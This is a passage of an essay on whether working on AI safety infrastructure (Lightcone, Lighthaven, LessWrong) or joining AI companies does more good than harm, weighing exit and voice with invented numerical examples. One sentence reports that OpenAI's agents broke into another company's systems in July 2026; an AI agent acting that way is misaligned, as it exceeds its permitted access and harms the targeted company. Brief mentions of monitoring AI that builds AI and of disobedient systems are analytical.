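Charging reduces the size effect. When Lightcone gave someone a free desk, they could spend the money they saved on more research. A conference that pays Lighthaven what it would have paid a hotel saves nothing, so the field gains only to the extent that Lighthaven is better than the hotel. Someone who depends on a free desk also has a reason to flatter whoever controls the guest list, and Habryka said that charging had made relations much less "weird and sycophantic".

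Whether an office does more good than harm depends on whom it helps. Suppose the old office had 100 users with the same mix as the pesticide field in the earlier example, half doing 1 unit of good each and half doing 3 units of harm each. If a desk makes each of them 10% more productive, the office adds 5 units of good and 15 of harm, a total of -10. Fifteen residents chosen entirely from the good half would instead add 1.5. If three of the fifteen are harmful, the total falls to 0.3, and with four it is -0.1. To do more good than harm, Lightcone would have to be right about more than three quarters of the people it chose. A host that can't judge people that well does less damage by helping fewer of them, but it still does some.

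Lightcone tries to steer what happens at Lighthaven by discounting the events it likes. But the full price keeps out only people who can't or won't pay it, and AI companies are among the customers best able to pay. One former donor complained that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the donor, Habryka also said he would let AI companies hold recruiting events there, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. If a company would otherwise recruit just as successfully at a hotel, the higher price moves money from AI development to Lightcone and does little harm. But if candidates come because they trust Lighthaven, the venue is again helping to staff the companies that worried Habryka in 2023.

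The building also creates pressure to find customers. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025), a December fundraising appeal, reported that Lighthaven had cost about $3.6 million that year, including $1 million in interest, and that rents roughly covered it. At $100 to $250 per person per day, that would take 14,400 to 36,000 days of paid attendance a year, the equivalent of 23 to 58 events with 250 people lasting two and a half days each. An organisation with that many places to fill can't be as selective as one that only has to pick 15 residents.

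A separate appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, says that about $500,000 of the previous year's funding supported Lighthaven, which ran more than 35 programmes and large events for many thousands of people. Donations therefore still subsidised some visitors, but they covered a much smaller share of the cost than at the old office.

*Lighthaven* (Philippon, 2025) lists MATS among the venue's events, along with the forecasting conference Manifest and LessOnline, a gathering for writers and readers connected with LessWrong. So Lightcone still supports the training of new safety researchers, one of the uses of the old office that had disappointed Pace. *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday* invited anyone to a free evening at the venue in June 2026, including people who knew nothing about the blog organising it.

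The Curve, a yearly conference on the future of AI, is much more selective. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) invited applications for 250 places at Lighthaven that October and promised a mix of AI company staff, government officials, critics, investors and journalists. The writer Eli Pariser attended that year and again in 2026. His *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026) describes a friendly gathering with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just below the surface. One panel discussed how to monitor and stop AI systems that build better AI systems. The event gave safety activists direct access to company executives, and this could influence the companies if the executives act on what they hear. The event could also make working for those companies seem more respectable to people who might otherwise have stayed away.

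Not all outsiders find the campus as open as Habryka does. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026), a hostile account of a Monday evening there in September, portrays the visitors as comfortable people enjoying a world they have made for themselves. One evening is weak evidence about a venue that holds dozens of programmes a year. But the organisers of The Curve say their guests all expect AI to transform society and are working to shape its course, so an event can draw guests from many professions and still leave out people who think the whole subject is a mistake.

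## Keeping LessWrong running despite the same doubts

Lightcone replaced its free desks with a venue that charges, but it couldn't do the same with LessWrong. Anyone can read the forum, and anyone whose posts pass moderation can write there, so Lightcone has much less say over whom it helps. Habryka kept it going anyway, and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, backed that choice. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two grants worth $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

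Habryka hadn't resolved his doubts. *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world* is a conversation he had with kave that September, six months after the office closed. They were trying out a new format for the site and warned readers that they were talking as friends do, without choosing their words carefully.

### Two conclusions from the same fear

Habryka argued that his efforts mostly strengthen the field and the field does harm, so he should mostly stop making them. At first kave thought he meant that he should work on fixing the field. When kave asked whether the argument was a moral rule or a calculation, Habryka answered that it was a plain expected-value argument, and that if it was right, he should "just go home or something".

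Fixing the field would have depended on his ability to steer it, which he expected to be weak. He felt like an employee of a company whose chief executive is easily fooled. He could do his job well and still have no control over what came of it.

He wished he could ignore the field and act on the world directly. But he builds infrastructure, which is useful only if other people do something good with it. He could have worked out and published his own ideas instead, but he wasn't sure Lightcone was suited to that.

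### The case for building anyway

kave defended building, for two reasons. The direct effects of good work are large, so a person with little influence over the field should simply try to do something good. And a field consists of what its members do, so anyone who builds something constructive has already changed it slightly and set an example. kave admitted that the first reason is weaker if Habryka's main effect is to strengthen everyone in the field indiscriminately, but thought that it probably wasn't.

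These reasons can be enough together even if neither is enough alone. For example, the earlier contribution of ten units to a harmful field of 1,000 has a size effect of -10. A direct effect of 6 wouldn't make up for that, and neither would improving the field by 0.4%, which is worth about 4. A contributor who achieved both would roughly break even.

kave argued that Habryka could choose whom he strengthened, because he could write comments, design features that encourage some kinds of discussion, decide which posts to promote, and recruit writers. Habryka agreed that he had some influence, but doubted that it would stop the site from becoming mainly a source of recruits for AI companies. He named two other dangers that it wouldn't prevent either. kave thought Habryka should worry about the recruits, but shouldn't reject a plan because it didn't address the other two dangers.

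This came from kave's fear that Habryka would keep flinching from one possible disaster to the next without resolving any of them. If three problems each take a year to solve, someone who spends four months on each will have solved none of them and built nothing in the meantime.

Lightcone later had some success with one item on kave's list. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend a month at Lighthaven and publish something every day. Lightcone reports that these writers produced 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and that their posts received an average score of 50 from readers' votes, compared with 27.8 for the rest. One reader found the range of topics much wider than in September. So Lightcone can change what people read on the forum within weeks, but that may not change where those readers go to work, which was Habryka's concern.

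The two did agree that some contributions are harder to misuse. Habryka mentioned clearer explanations of the dangers of AI, and facts about alignment research that readers can check for themselves. He worried that competing for money and staff would require more than this, but said he might be wrong.

### A judgement that the field can distort

Habryka also feared that he would come to see some people as deeply immoral when they were only being reasonable, and that he wouldn't notice any pressure to think so. kave suggested how this might happen. Everyone admires a new AI safety organisation, α, which finally seems to be making progress. A second organisation, β, won't drop projects that get in α's way. Habryka grows angry with β and steers people who ask him for career advice away from it. None of this requires anyone to lie to him. Habryka agreed that it could go roughly like that.

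kave then treated the problem as one of noisy information, which lowers the expected value of what Habryka does and makes the results more variable. He could accept this, give up, or look for a way round it. Habryka answered that he would feel quite differently if that were all. He expected his social surroundings to change what he believed about the research itself, including which approaches to alignment were correct and how likely AI was to end in catastrophe.

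He needs those beliefs to estimate whether the field does good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the field's work follows an approach worth +3 per unit if it is sound and -3 if it only helps companies sell stronger systems. The other half is worth -1 per unit. If q is the probability that the approach is sound, the average value per unit is:

3q - 2

The average changes from negative to positive when q passes two thirds. If his colleagues' enthusiasm has raised his estimate of q from 0.6 to 0.7, the average rises from -0.2 to +0.1, and he will conclude that the field does good without knowing why he changed his mind.

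Asking colleagues may not correct Habryka's estimate of the field, because the same surroundings influence them too, much as the leading physicists of 1939 shared the same doubts about the bomb. He can't just adjust his estimate downwards either, because he doesn't know which way it is wrong. His friends and salary come from the field, which is likely to make him judge it too kindly, but he also spends his days investigating its scandals, which may make him judge it too harshly.

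Because he distrusts his own judgement, he has reason to give more weight to people who don't depend on the field, and to arrange his work so that less depends on his opinion of others. That distrust gives him no particular reason to leave, since his belief that the field does harm comes from the same judgement.

### Ways to rely on it less

Much of the conversation was about such arrangements. Habryka had taken it upon himself to investigate misconduct in his community and warn people about it. He thought a lot of the good he had done might have come from this work, but it alienated people and made it hard to think clearly.

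Habryka could narrow the job of running LessWrong by judging people only on what they post there, since the quality of a post doesn't depend on who wrote it. kave liked this idea, but it made Habryka sad. He wondered what he would then do for promising young researchers who trusted the people around them too much. He had also found it hard to separate conduct on the site from conduct elsewhere. He had been slower to ban people who had done good work elsewhere, and when others objected, he had to defend himself by judging everything the person had ever done. He thought simple rules about when outside conduct counts might help.

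In a narrower job, he would judge fewer people, so any distortion in his judgement would do less harm to others. His view of the research could still be distorted, though, and he needs that view to tell whether LessWrong does any good.

If Habryka went on investigating, he would need to choose his cases. kave warned that the accusations reaching him would not be a fair sample, and that people could swamp him with them unless he picked some at random. Habryka preferred to investigate a complaint only if a five-minute summary made it sound serious enough. This saves time, but an accuser who knows about the threshold can write a more alarming summary. Suppose 20 of 100 complaints are true, and the summaries of all 20 pass, along with a quarter of the false ones. He will open 40 cases, and half of them will concern innocent people. If he chose at random, exaggerating would not make an investigation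 more likely, but only about one in five of his cases would be genuine, and he would miss many of the worst.

They also disagreed about how forcefully to act on doubtful evidence. kave suggested that someone who may be getting misleading information should be less confident and less forceful. Habryka agreed that he should state his confidence accurately, but thought that people ignore moderate measures. Nothing combines many people's moderate concerns into a decision, he argued, so nothing happens unless one person pushes hard. kave pointed out that, by this reasoning, someone who is 60% sure that a person is a bad actor would demand that person's exile. If that confidence is accurate, four in ten of the people driven out this way will be innocent. A body that could weigh many people's doubts together would be better than either holding back or pushing hard alone, and Habryka later wished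 that the field had one.

Paying people for good work could make these verdicts matter less to them. As Habryka saw it, the main reward for good work in his community is good standing, which people can enjoy only while they keep it. An argument about the quality of someone's work is therefore also an argument about whether they still belong. Someone paid in cash can still spend it after falling out with everybody. Habryka objected that paying cash was expensive, that other people controlled most of the money, and that a hierarchy based on merit was useful in some ways. kave thought that a community whose only reward is its own esteem is in trouble, and mentioned housing, academic publication and outside contacts as other rewards. Whoever hands out these rewards still has to judge the work, but a mistake does less harm to the recipient.

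Finally, Habryka considered judging more posts himself, by publicly giving his overall opinion on most of the popular ones until readers could use his taste as a reference point. He didn't think LessWrong's subjects offered enough firm tests to rank contributions without deferring to the field's established figures. He expected measurable targets to produce a lot of mechanistic interpretability (research into how neural networks work internally) from people who were good at scoring well on the measure.

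This work relies on the same judgement that he distrusts. But readers can reply to his comments, whereas they never see the private opinions that affect whom he hires or advises. The work also takes a lot of time. Lightcone Infrastructure says that by the end of 2025 he was reading the site for about two hours a day and had spent much of the year thinking and writing about moderation, partly to explain some prominent bans.

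### Evidence from other people

Open Philanthropy had collected reports from other people that could provide a check on Habryka's estimate of his own effect. In 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people whose work on catastrophic risks it considered especially promising, and asked what had influenced them. Of the roughly 350 people who answered the second survey, about 40 put LessWrong (not counting its founder's writing) among their four most important influences, while about 125 named 80,000 Hours.

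Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for the foundation's goals, but he warned that the surveys couldn't measure harm well. Respondents were included because their careers had gone in a direction the foundation liked, so someone who had discovered AI through LessWrong and gone on to build stronger systems would probably not have been invited.

Evidence of influence also doesn't show whether the influence is good. Lightcone Infrastructure counted 4.2 million users of LessWrong in 2025, and claims that its ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone presents this in a fundraising appeal as a reason to donate, but a reader who shares Habryka's fears could take it as a reason not to. Habryka wrote in the same appeal that his estimates of impact assume that the ideas improve the world,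 which he doesn't consider obvious.

Rose also pointed out that someone might agree that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would be better held somewhere else. The argument would then be about what that other place would have been like. One donor gave $10,000 even though he worried that politicians might take the dangers of AI less seriously because they associate the subject with "nerdy weirdos" rather than eminent professors. If so, he thought, the world might have been better off without the site.

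Whether LessWrong kept running also depended on donors. Habryka expected to shut down Lightcone Infrastructure if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. He would have found a home for LessWrong's existing content, but didn't expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. Lightcone raised $1,457,155 through one donation website alone.

### Nothing, or a patchwork

In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), Habryka writes that he sometimes considers quitting, and that friends ask him whether he really thinks the world would be better without the AI safety movement or LessWrong. He suspects they imagine that nothing would take the place of either. He imagines a patchwork of small, confused groups that barely achieve anything but don't all fail together.

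He worries that large movements get captured, meaning that they are taken over by people whose aims differ from the founders', or by incentives that favor other aims. In one of his parables, a brilliant scientist founds a new field. Her success attracts researchers who see an easy way to publish, and they produce showy results on simpler, related problems. She dislikes conflict and doesn't think it's her job to stop them. Twenty years later, the original problems remain unsolved and most of the scientists who joined early have left. The field had become valuable and had no way to keep people out, so it deteriorated even though nobody meant to ruin it.

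An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose a large movement does 10 units of good if it stays on course and 10 units of harm if it is captured, and the probability of capture is 40%. Its expected value is 6 - 4 = +2, which is better than nothing. Now suppose ten small groups would each do 0.5 units of good, or 0.5 units of harm if captured, and each has a 20% probability of capture. Their total expected value is 10 × (0.4 - 0.1) = +3, even though they could do at most half as much good as the movement. The movement would have to reduce its probability of capture below 35% to do better than the small groups.

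The result depends on small groups being harder to capture or less worth capturing. If their risk were also 40%, the patchwork would be worth only +1 and the movement would be worth more. Having the groups fail separately doesn't change the expected value, but it makes total failure far less likely, which matters if there would be no second chance.

Habryka accepts that many problems need coordination, and he isn't against concentrating power. He concludes only that people whose plans would concentrate it should work out beforehand how they will protect it from corruption and from rivals. He doesn't think it's enough to answer that the people in charge will be good and honest.

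The patchwork is a natural comparison for somebody about to found a movement, but somebody thinking of leaving an existing one has to compare it with the same movement without her. If her departure would raise the risk of capture in the example from 40% to 45%, it would reduce the value by one unit, even though the patchwork would have been the better choice at the start. Habryka seemed to recognise this in a comment. He thought he had made things slightly easier to defend, so perhaps he shouldn't quit but others should. He agreed that LessWrong would probably remain the most important forum on AI unless he closed it or started a competitor, so he has more power than most to undo what he built. But closing it wouldn't suddenly create the small groups that might have formed in its place.

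Habryka doesn't think LessWrong is easy to defend. It has no formal membership, and he would be surprised if its culture were still roughly what he wants in ten years. He could think of almost no online communities that had kept to their founders' aims. When a reader suggested Wikipedia, he answered that it had lost its way about ten years ago but was still doing far more good than harm. So by his own account, an institution can drift far from its purpose and still be worth having. Another reader expected that LessWrong would at worst become dull and fade away. If a captured movement did no harm, the one in the example would be worth +6 and would easily beat the patchwork. But Habryka fears supplying AI companies with staff, which would be worse than becoming dull.

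### Whether coordination makes capture easier

One reader of *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* thought Habryka had the relationship backwards, at least for AI safety, because powerful outsiders usually take over divided groups. The Spanish exploited rivalries between peoples in the Americas, and the Persian Empire paid for wars between Greek cities.

Habryka accepted much of this. He complained that the AI safety movement combines the disadvantages of both forms. It is large enough to attract money and talent, but it follows the prevailing mood and whoever currently has the most prestige, and nobody can decide who belongs. He would feel better if it had formal membership and something like courts, or if it had stayed smaller. He estimated that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies, and he thought the field's shared sense of how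 hard alignment is therefore largely follows those companies' incentives. He thought it might have been better if several existing fields had each studied the problem separately, even with worse tools.

Another reader compared the Catholic Church with Protestantism. A central organisation can go wrong all at once if somebody captures its leadership, but more often it becomes slow and timid. A decentralised movement produces wild offshoots that nobody has the authority to disown. On this account, a contributor can't learn much from size alone, and she should ask whether her work adds more to what an intruder could take or to the members' ability to stop him. Doubling LessWrong's readership gives an intruder more to take, while better moderation helps members stop him. In 2023 Habryka told kave that the site could resist capture only if it learned to judge people's character before giving them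 status, or if it held nothing worth taking. He thought it would hold nothing worth taking only if it fell far short of its potential.

A different objection was that people should worry about whether criticism reaches those in charge and changes what they do, rather than about defence. Everyone gets some things wrong, so a system that good people can defend may still be a bad one. On this view, an institution that has stopped accepting criticism has probably already gone wrong.

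This seems the stronger objection, given what Habryka had said about his own judgement. A founder with a distorted view of his field could defend his institution very well and keep out the people who were right. Another reader noted that no good leader believes at the time that he is gathering too much power. If so, asking whether you can defend an institution will mostly restrain people who were already careful. Someone else suggested building the safeguards into an organisation's structure and incentives, so that they don't depend on the founder thinking clearly. But people can also use criticism to capture an institution, as with the accusations against β in kave's example, so an institution that listens to everyone still needs a way to decide whom to believe.

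### Against innocence as an aim

Many readers took the essay as a general warning against gaining power. The next day Habryka published a sequel, which he later called controversial, arguing for the other half of the principle: "let goodness conquer all that it can defend". He objects to treating innocence as the ideal of virtue. Nobody blames people for power they never sought, so quitting can feel safe even when it is the worse mistake. People who have seen terrible things may also confuse their exhaustion with wisdom.

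Habryka considers the meeting at which Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work at Los Alamos, complained to President Truman about his part in building the atomic bomb. He has gone back and forth over which of them was right. Oppenheimer could see that his invention had escaped his control. But Truman couldn't resign from the problem, and feeling guilty would not have relieved him of responsibility for it.

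Habryka then chose what he thought was the hardest case for his view. He is glad that Europeans colonised North America, despite the killing, the expulsions and the diseases, because it led to the United States and its democracy. He thinks that someone who could only abandon the whole project or let it continue should have let it continue, while fighting to hold the perpetrators to account. He allowed that it might have been better to stop the first settlers.

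Many readers objected strongly. One argued that the atrocities were not necessary for democracy, because slavery and the expulsion of native peoples had delayed and weakened it. Others denied that the only choice was between the whole project and nothing. They also said that living Americans can't declare the outcome worthwhile on behalf of the people it destroyed. Habryka agreed that many of the evils had achieved nothing and that people should have spent their efforts opposing them, but he didn't accept that the whole project should therefore have stopped. He thought the harm would have outweighed the good if the country had kept slavery.

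The first objection matters to a contributor because, if a field could do the same good without the harm, a positive total doesn't excuse anyone from trying to remove the harm. She can stay and oppose it. Habryka said that people around him were doing some things that might help humanity survive and others that were simply bad, and that he had to decide whether to stay and fix this or start again elsewhere. He thought one had to tolerate some evil for the sake of good.

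He also thought that good institutions can last, since the United States was nearly 250 years old. But they need more than good rules. OpenAI's founders wrote ambitious safeguards into its constitution and chose principled people for its board, and in his view the arrangement failed almost as soon as anything tested it. He considers it one of the field's biggest mistakes that the board members didn't serve full time.

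When a reader asked about people who do serious wrong while contributing to AI safety, Habryka answered that if attempts to bring them to justice aren't working, "then you maybe want to think about quitting". This test is easier to apply than estimating the field's total value, because a person can usually tell whether her objections have changed anything. But he didn't say how many attempts must fail before someone should consider quitting, and the MSF sections had also left that question open in Kigali.

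## Joining, staying at or leaving an AI company

Habryka fears that LessWrong mainly supplies AI companies with staff. The people who take those jobs face much the same question as he does, but none of them can close OpenAI or Anthropic. They can decide whether to join, and once there they can argue for changes or leave.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Economists usually rely on exit, since a firm that loses customers loses money and so has a reason to improve. Hirschman noticed that exit can also leave a bad organisation unchanged. Nigeria's state railway kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, switched to lorries, and the government covered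 the railway's losses. Hirschman thought state schools could decline in the same way if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

In his account, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. It helps an organisation when it keeps the most demanding members long enough for them to be heard. But managers can safely ignore someone who would never leave, so voice tends to be stronger when people can still leave.

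Unlike a customer who switches to another make of car, a researcher who leaves an AI company because its systems could kill everyone is still affected by what the company does. She is in just as much danger as before, so she still has a stake in who remains there to object.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. In late 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document, now called a constitution, that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith writes that he thinks advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for preventing this. He adds that a wiser world would not let any company use today's knowledge to build superintelligence,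 meaning AI far more capable than people.

He reconciles this with taking the job by separating the company's overall effect from his own. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like. A leading AI company can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, show other companies how to test for it, and warn governments with more authority than an outsider. Carlsmith thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he notes that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusts any argument that relies on the company doing good even when that would cripple its business.

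Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, he wouldn't treat that as decisive. He accepts that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen what it already does, but their particular work can still outweigh this. He cites Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and says he knows people doing good at institutions much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

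This is the earlier distinction between the next unit in a field and the average one, and it has the same weakness, because a company can use a contribution for its own purposes. Giving a chatbot a better character may make it both safer and easier to sell, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too scrupulous about not speeding up AI, though he sees arguments on both sides.

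He grants several other objections:

- **Relevance:** Most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He replies that a system could also cause a disaster by obeying badly written ones, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may be unclear.
- **Concentration:** Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that a mistake they share could affect much of the field. Carlsmith accepts that he is making this worse.
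- **Freedom to speak:** He needs approval only for public writing about his work at Anthropic, but he expects informal pressure too. If he can't write what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.
- **Judgement:** His colleagues may change his mind for bad reasons. He published his main views before joining and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree, but he won't promise never to move closer to Anthropic's view.
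- **Endorsement:** His presence may lead people to trust the company too much. He wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement is.

He also grants that shares in the company could bias him, and plans to live so that he could afford for them to lose their value. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why he would take shares when his job might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The objection seems right, because although being able to afford a loss makes it easier to bear, he would still be much richer if he concluded that further training was safe.

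Another reader pointed out that Carlsmith could have campaigned for an international treaty to restrain all the companies, and that the essay doesn't compare the job with doing that. This is a real gap. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about what else he could do with his time, but he declines to go into details. His counterfactual effect depends on that comparison, so nobody else can check the most important part of his reasoning. The same reader also thought the essay was a complete case against working at Anthropic with the opposite conclusion attached, which is unfair to an argument that depends on weighing considerations. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, a biography from 2026, confirms that he went on to work on Claude's constitution.

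### Refusing the work, or most of it

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against working at an AI company. It says that no company has a workable way to align systems smarter than people, and that none seems likely to find one in time. One more researcher won't improve the odds much, even if she resists the company's incentives, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from taking an important discovery elsewhere. Since nobody knows how large a model can get before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, the post concludes that all work towards that point is irresponsible.

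If one more researcher hardly changes the odds of success, she may hardly change the speed of development either, so the post needs a reason to expect her to do more harm than good. The reason it gives is that making a superintelligence safe takes far more resources than just making it work, and the leading companies spend most of theirs on making it work. That is a good reason not to join a team that builds stronger models, but a weaker reason to turn down a job guarding existing models against theft.

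80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) summarises its recommendation as "it's complicated". It suggests considering jobs in alignment, information security and some kinds of policy. It advises against most others, including marketing, operations and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. Its rule of thumb, with exceptions, is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI closer. It doesn't accept the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, partly because high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent.

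One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted was less worried about small contributions. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would have enlarged that group by only 1/6,000, and she might learn things that later made her much more useful to safety. But a small contribution to a very large harm can still matter. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out the argument, but is wary of it because people can use it to justify almost anything.

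Anyone who joins should be ready to quit. That means keeping savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and noticing if managers change her job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety roles to try for different ones. These precautions protect her judgement, and they should also give her objections more weight, since her managers will know she can leave. Shares that she receives only after a fixed period, however, keep her at the company as loyalty would but give her a reason to stay quiet while she waits.

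### What leaving has changed

Seven OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company over safety left in 2021 to found Anthropic. In spring 2024, several senior people left OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control systems much smarter than people. They complained of a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Both episodes fit Hirschman's account of the railway, because the people most likely to object had left. But the superalignment researchers may not have given up much influence by leaving, since their team couldn't get the resources it needed.

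Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, also left OpenAI in 2024. Until that May, the company used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or revealing that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose his shares. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the practice. This is one of the clearest changes these departures helped bring about, and it made later departures more useful because people who left could explain why.

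In June, Kokotajlo joined a public call for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. The signatories included eleven current and former OpenAI workers and two from Google DeepMind (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). Barrabi (2024), in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, quotes Kokotajlo's complaint that companies had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* calls the forecast influential and urges current staff to use their own influence before it disappears. An employee could hardly have published it with the same freedom, but it's hard to say what any company did differently because of the forecast.

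Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". At first he had only meant to leave, because he felt he couldn't be part of the work any more. Some of Fiona Terry's MSF colleagues in Kigali told her they had the same motive.

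Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to win would eventually make it cut corners. Objecting from inside the company is poorly suited to that concern, since a manager can correct a bad test but can't easily answer an employee who thinks the company shouldn't be racing at all.

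Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, partly thanks to Hubinger, who stayed at the company. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right that people at Anthropic believed AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that the resignation gained attention after this reply from a more senior colleague. Without it, an outsider could have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee, and Hubinger might never have spoken so bluntly if Coxon hadn't resigned. They probably achieved more together than either would have alone.

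Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leaders agreed after Coxon's resignation, but that doesn't show that Coxon caused the agreement. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that month that Sam Altman already thought companies might have to pace development. In early September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to coordinate. Coxon may have brought the announcement forward by days or weeks.

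By November he was less hopeful about persuading the companies. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) describes him outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, saying that only political action would slow the companies down. He had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving early but still owned OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money". After people mocked him for wanting to keep the money, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. Until he does, he still profits when OpenAI grows.

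### What voice has changed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress, including ways to check that every company was keeping to the same limits.

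The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert quoted in Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said that many of them didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. This probably helps explain why so many people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories disagree with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and a demand for an immediate pause would have divided them.

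The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is hard to call dissent, because chief executives signed it. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter was still useful because it showed employees of rival companies that many others shared their worry. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT and is now at another AI company, gave this as his reason for signing. But not everyone felt free to sign by name, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's launch-day copy were anonymous.

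Some employees have tried to change what their own companies do. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on how it could use their systems. Staff at OpenAI have also raised concerns about the company's political activities, and 80,000 Hours credits them with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments". Winning such commitments is a smaller aim than slowing AI development, but the result is easier to trace to the people who spoke up.

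The most effective use of employee power so far may have been a threat to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 for allegedly being dishonest, employees threatened to quit, and he returned and replaced the board. The threat worked because so many people made it together. But the board was responsible for keeping OpenAI to its charitable mission, so employee pressure does not always make a company more cautious.

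Employees' doubts now seem to matter more inside AI companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, recounts late-November reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Only people inside the company could say how much the staff influenced that decision.

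### One choice among many

So far we have judged each person's choice separately, but an employee who asks only what her own departure would change can make a serious mistake. Suppose 20 employees object to a risky plan, and their managers will drop it only if at least 15 of them press the objection. The objection can still succeed if five leave, but not if six do. If seven leave, no single departure makes a difference, because the objection would still have failed if any one of them had stayed. Yet their departures together defeated it, much as Glover's bandits together took the villagers' lunch one bean at a time.

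In an example with invented values, stopping the plan is worth 30 units, and each person who leaves can do 1 unit more good elsewhere. If everyone stays, the total is 30. If exactly five leave, it is 35. If everyone leaves, it is 20. An employee who expects all her colleagues to stay should leave, because that raises the total from 30 to 31. If she expects them all to leave, she should leave too, because the objection would fail even if she stayed. When all 20 employees reason this way, they all leave, and the total is 20, the lowest of the three.

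Uncertainty about how many others will leave can give her a reason to stay. Her choice decides the outcome only if exactly five of the other 19 leave. If each of them has an independent 20% chance of leaving, the probability of that is about 16%, so the expected loss from leaving is about 4.9 units, and she gains only 1. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is under 3% and the expected loss is about 0.8 units, so she should leave.

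But people who work together rarely decide independently. They read the same news and arguments, so they tend to leave at the same time. If each of 20 employees has an independent 10% chance of leaving, the objection fails only about 1% of the time. If a single event with a 10% chance would drive all 20 out, the objection fails 10% of the time, even though each employee's chance of leaving is still 10%.

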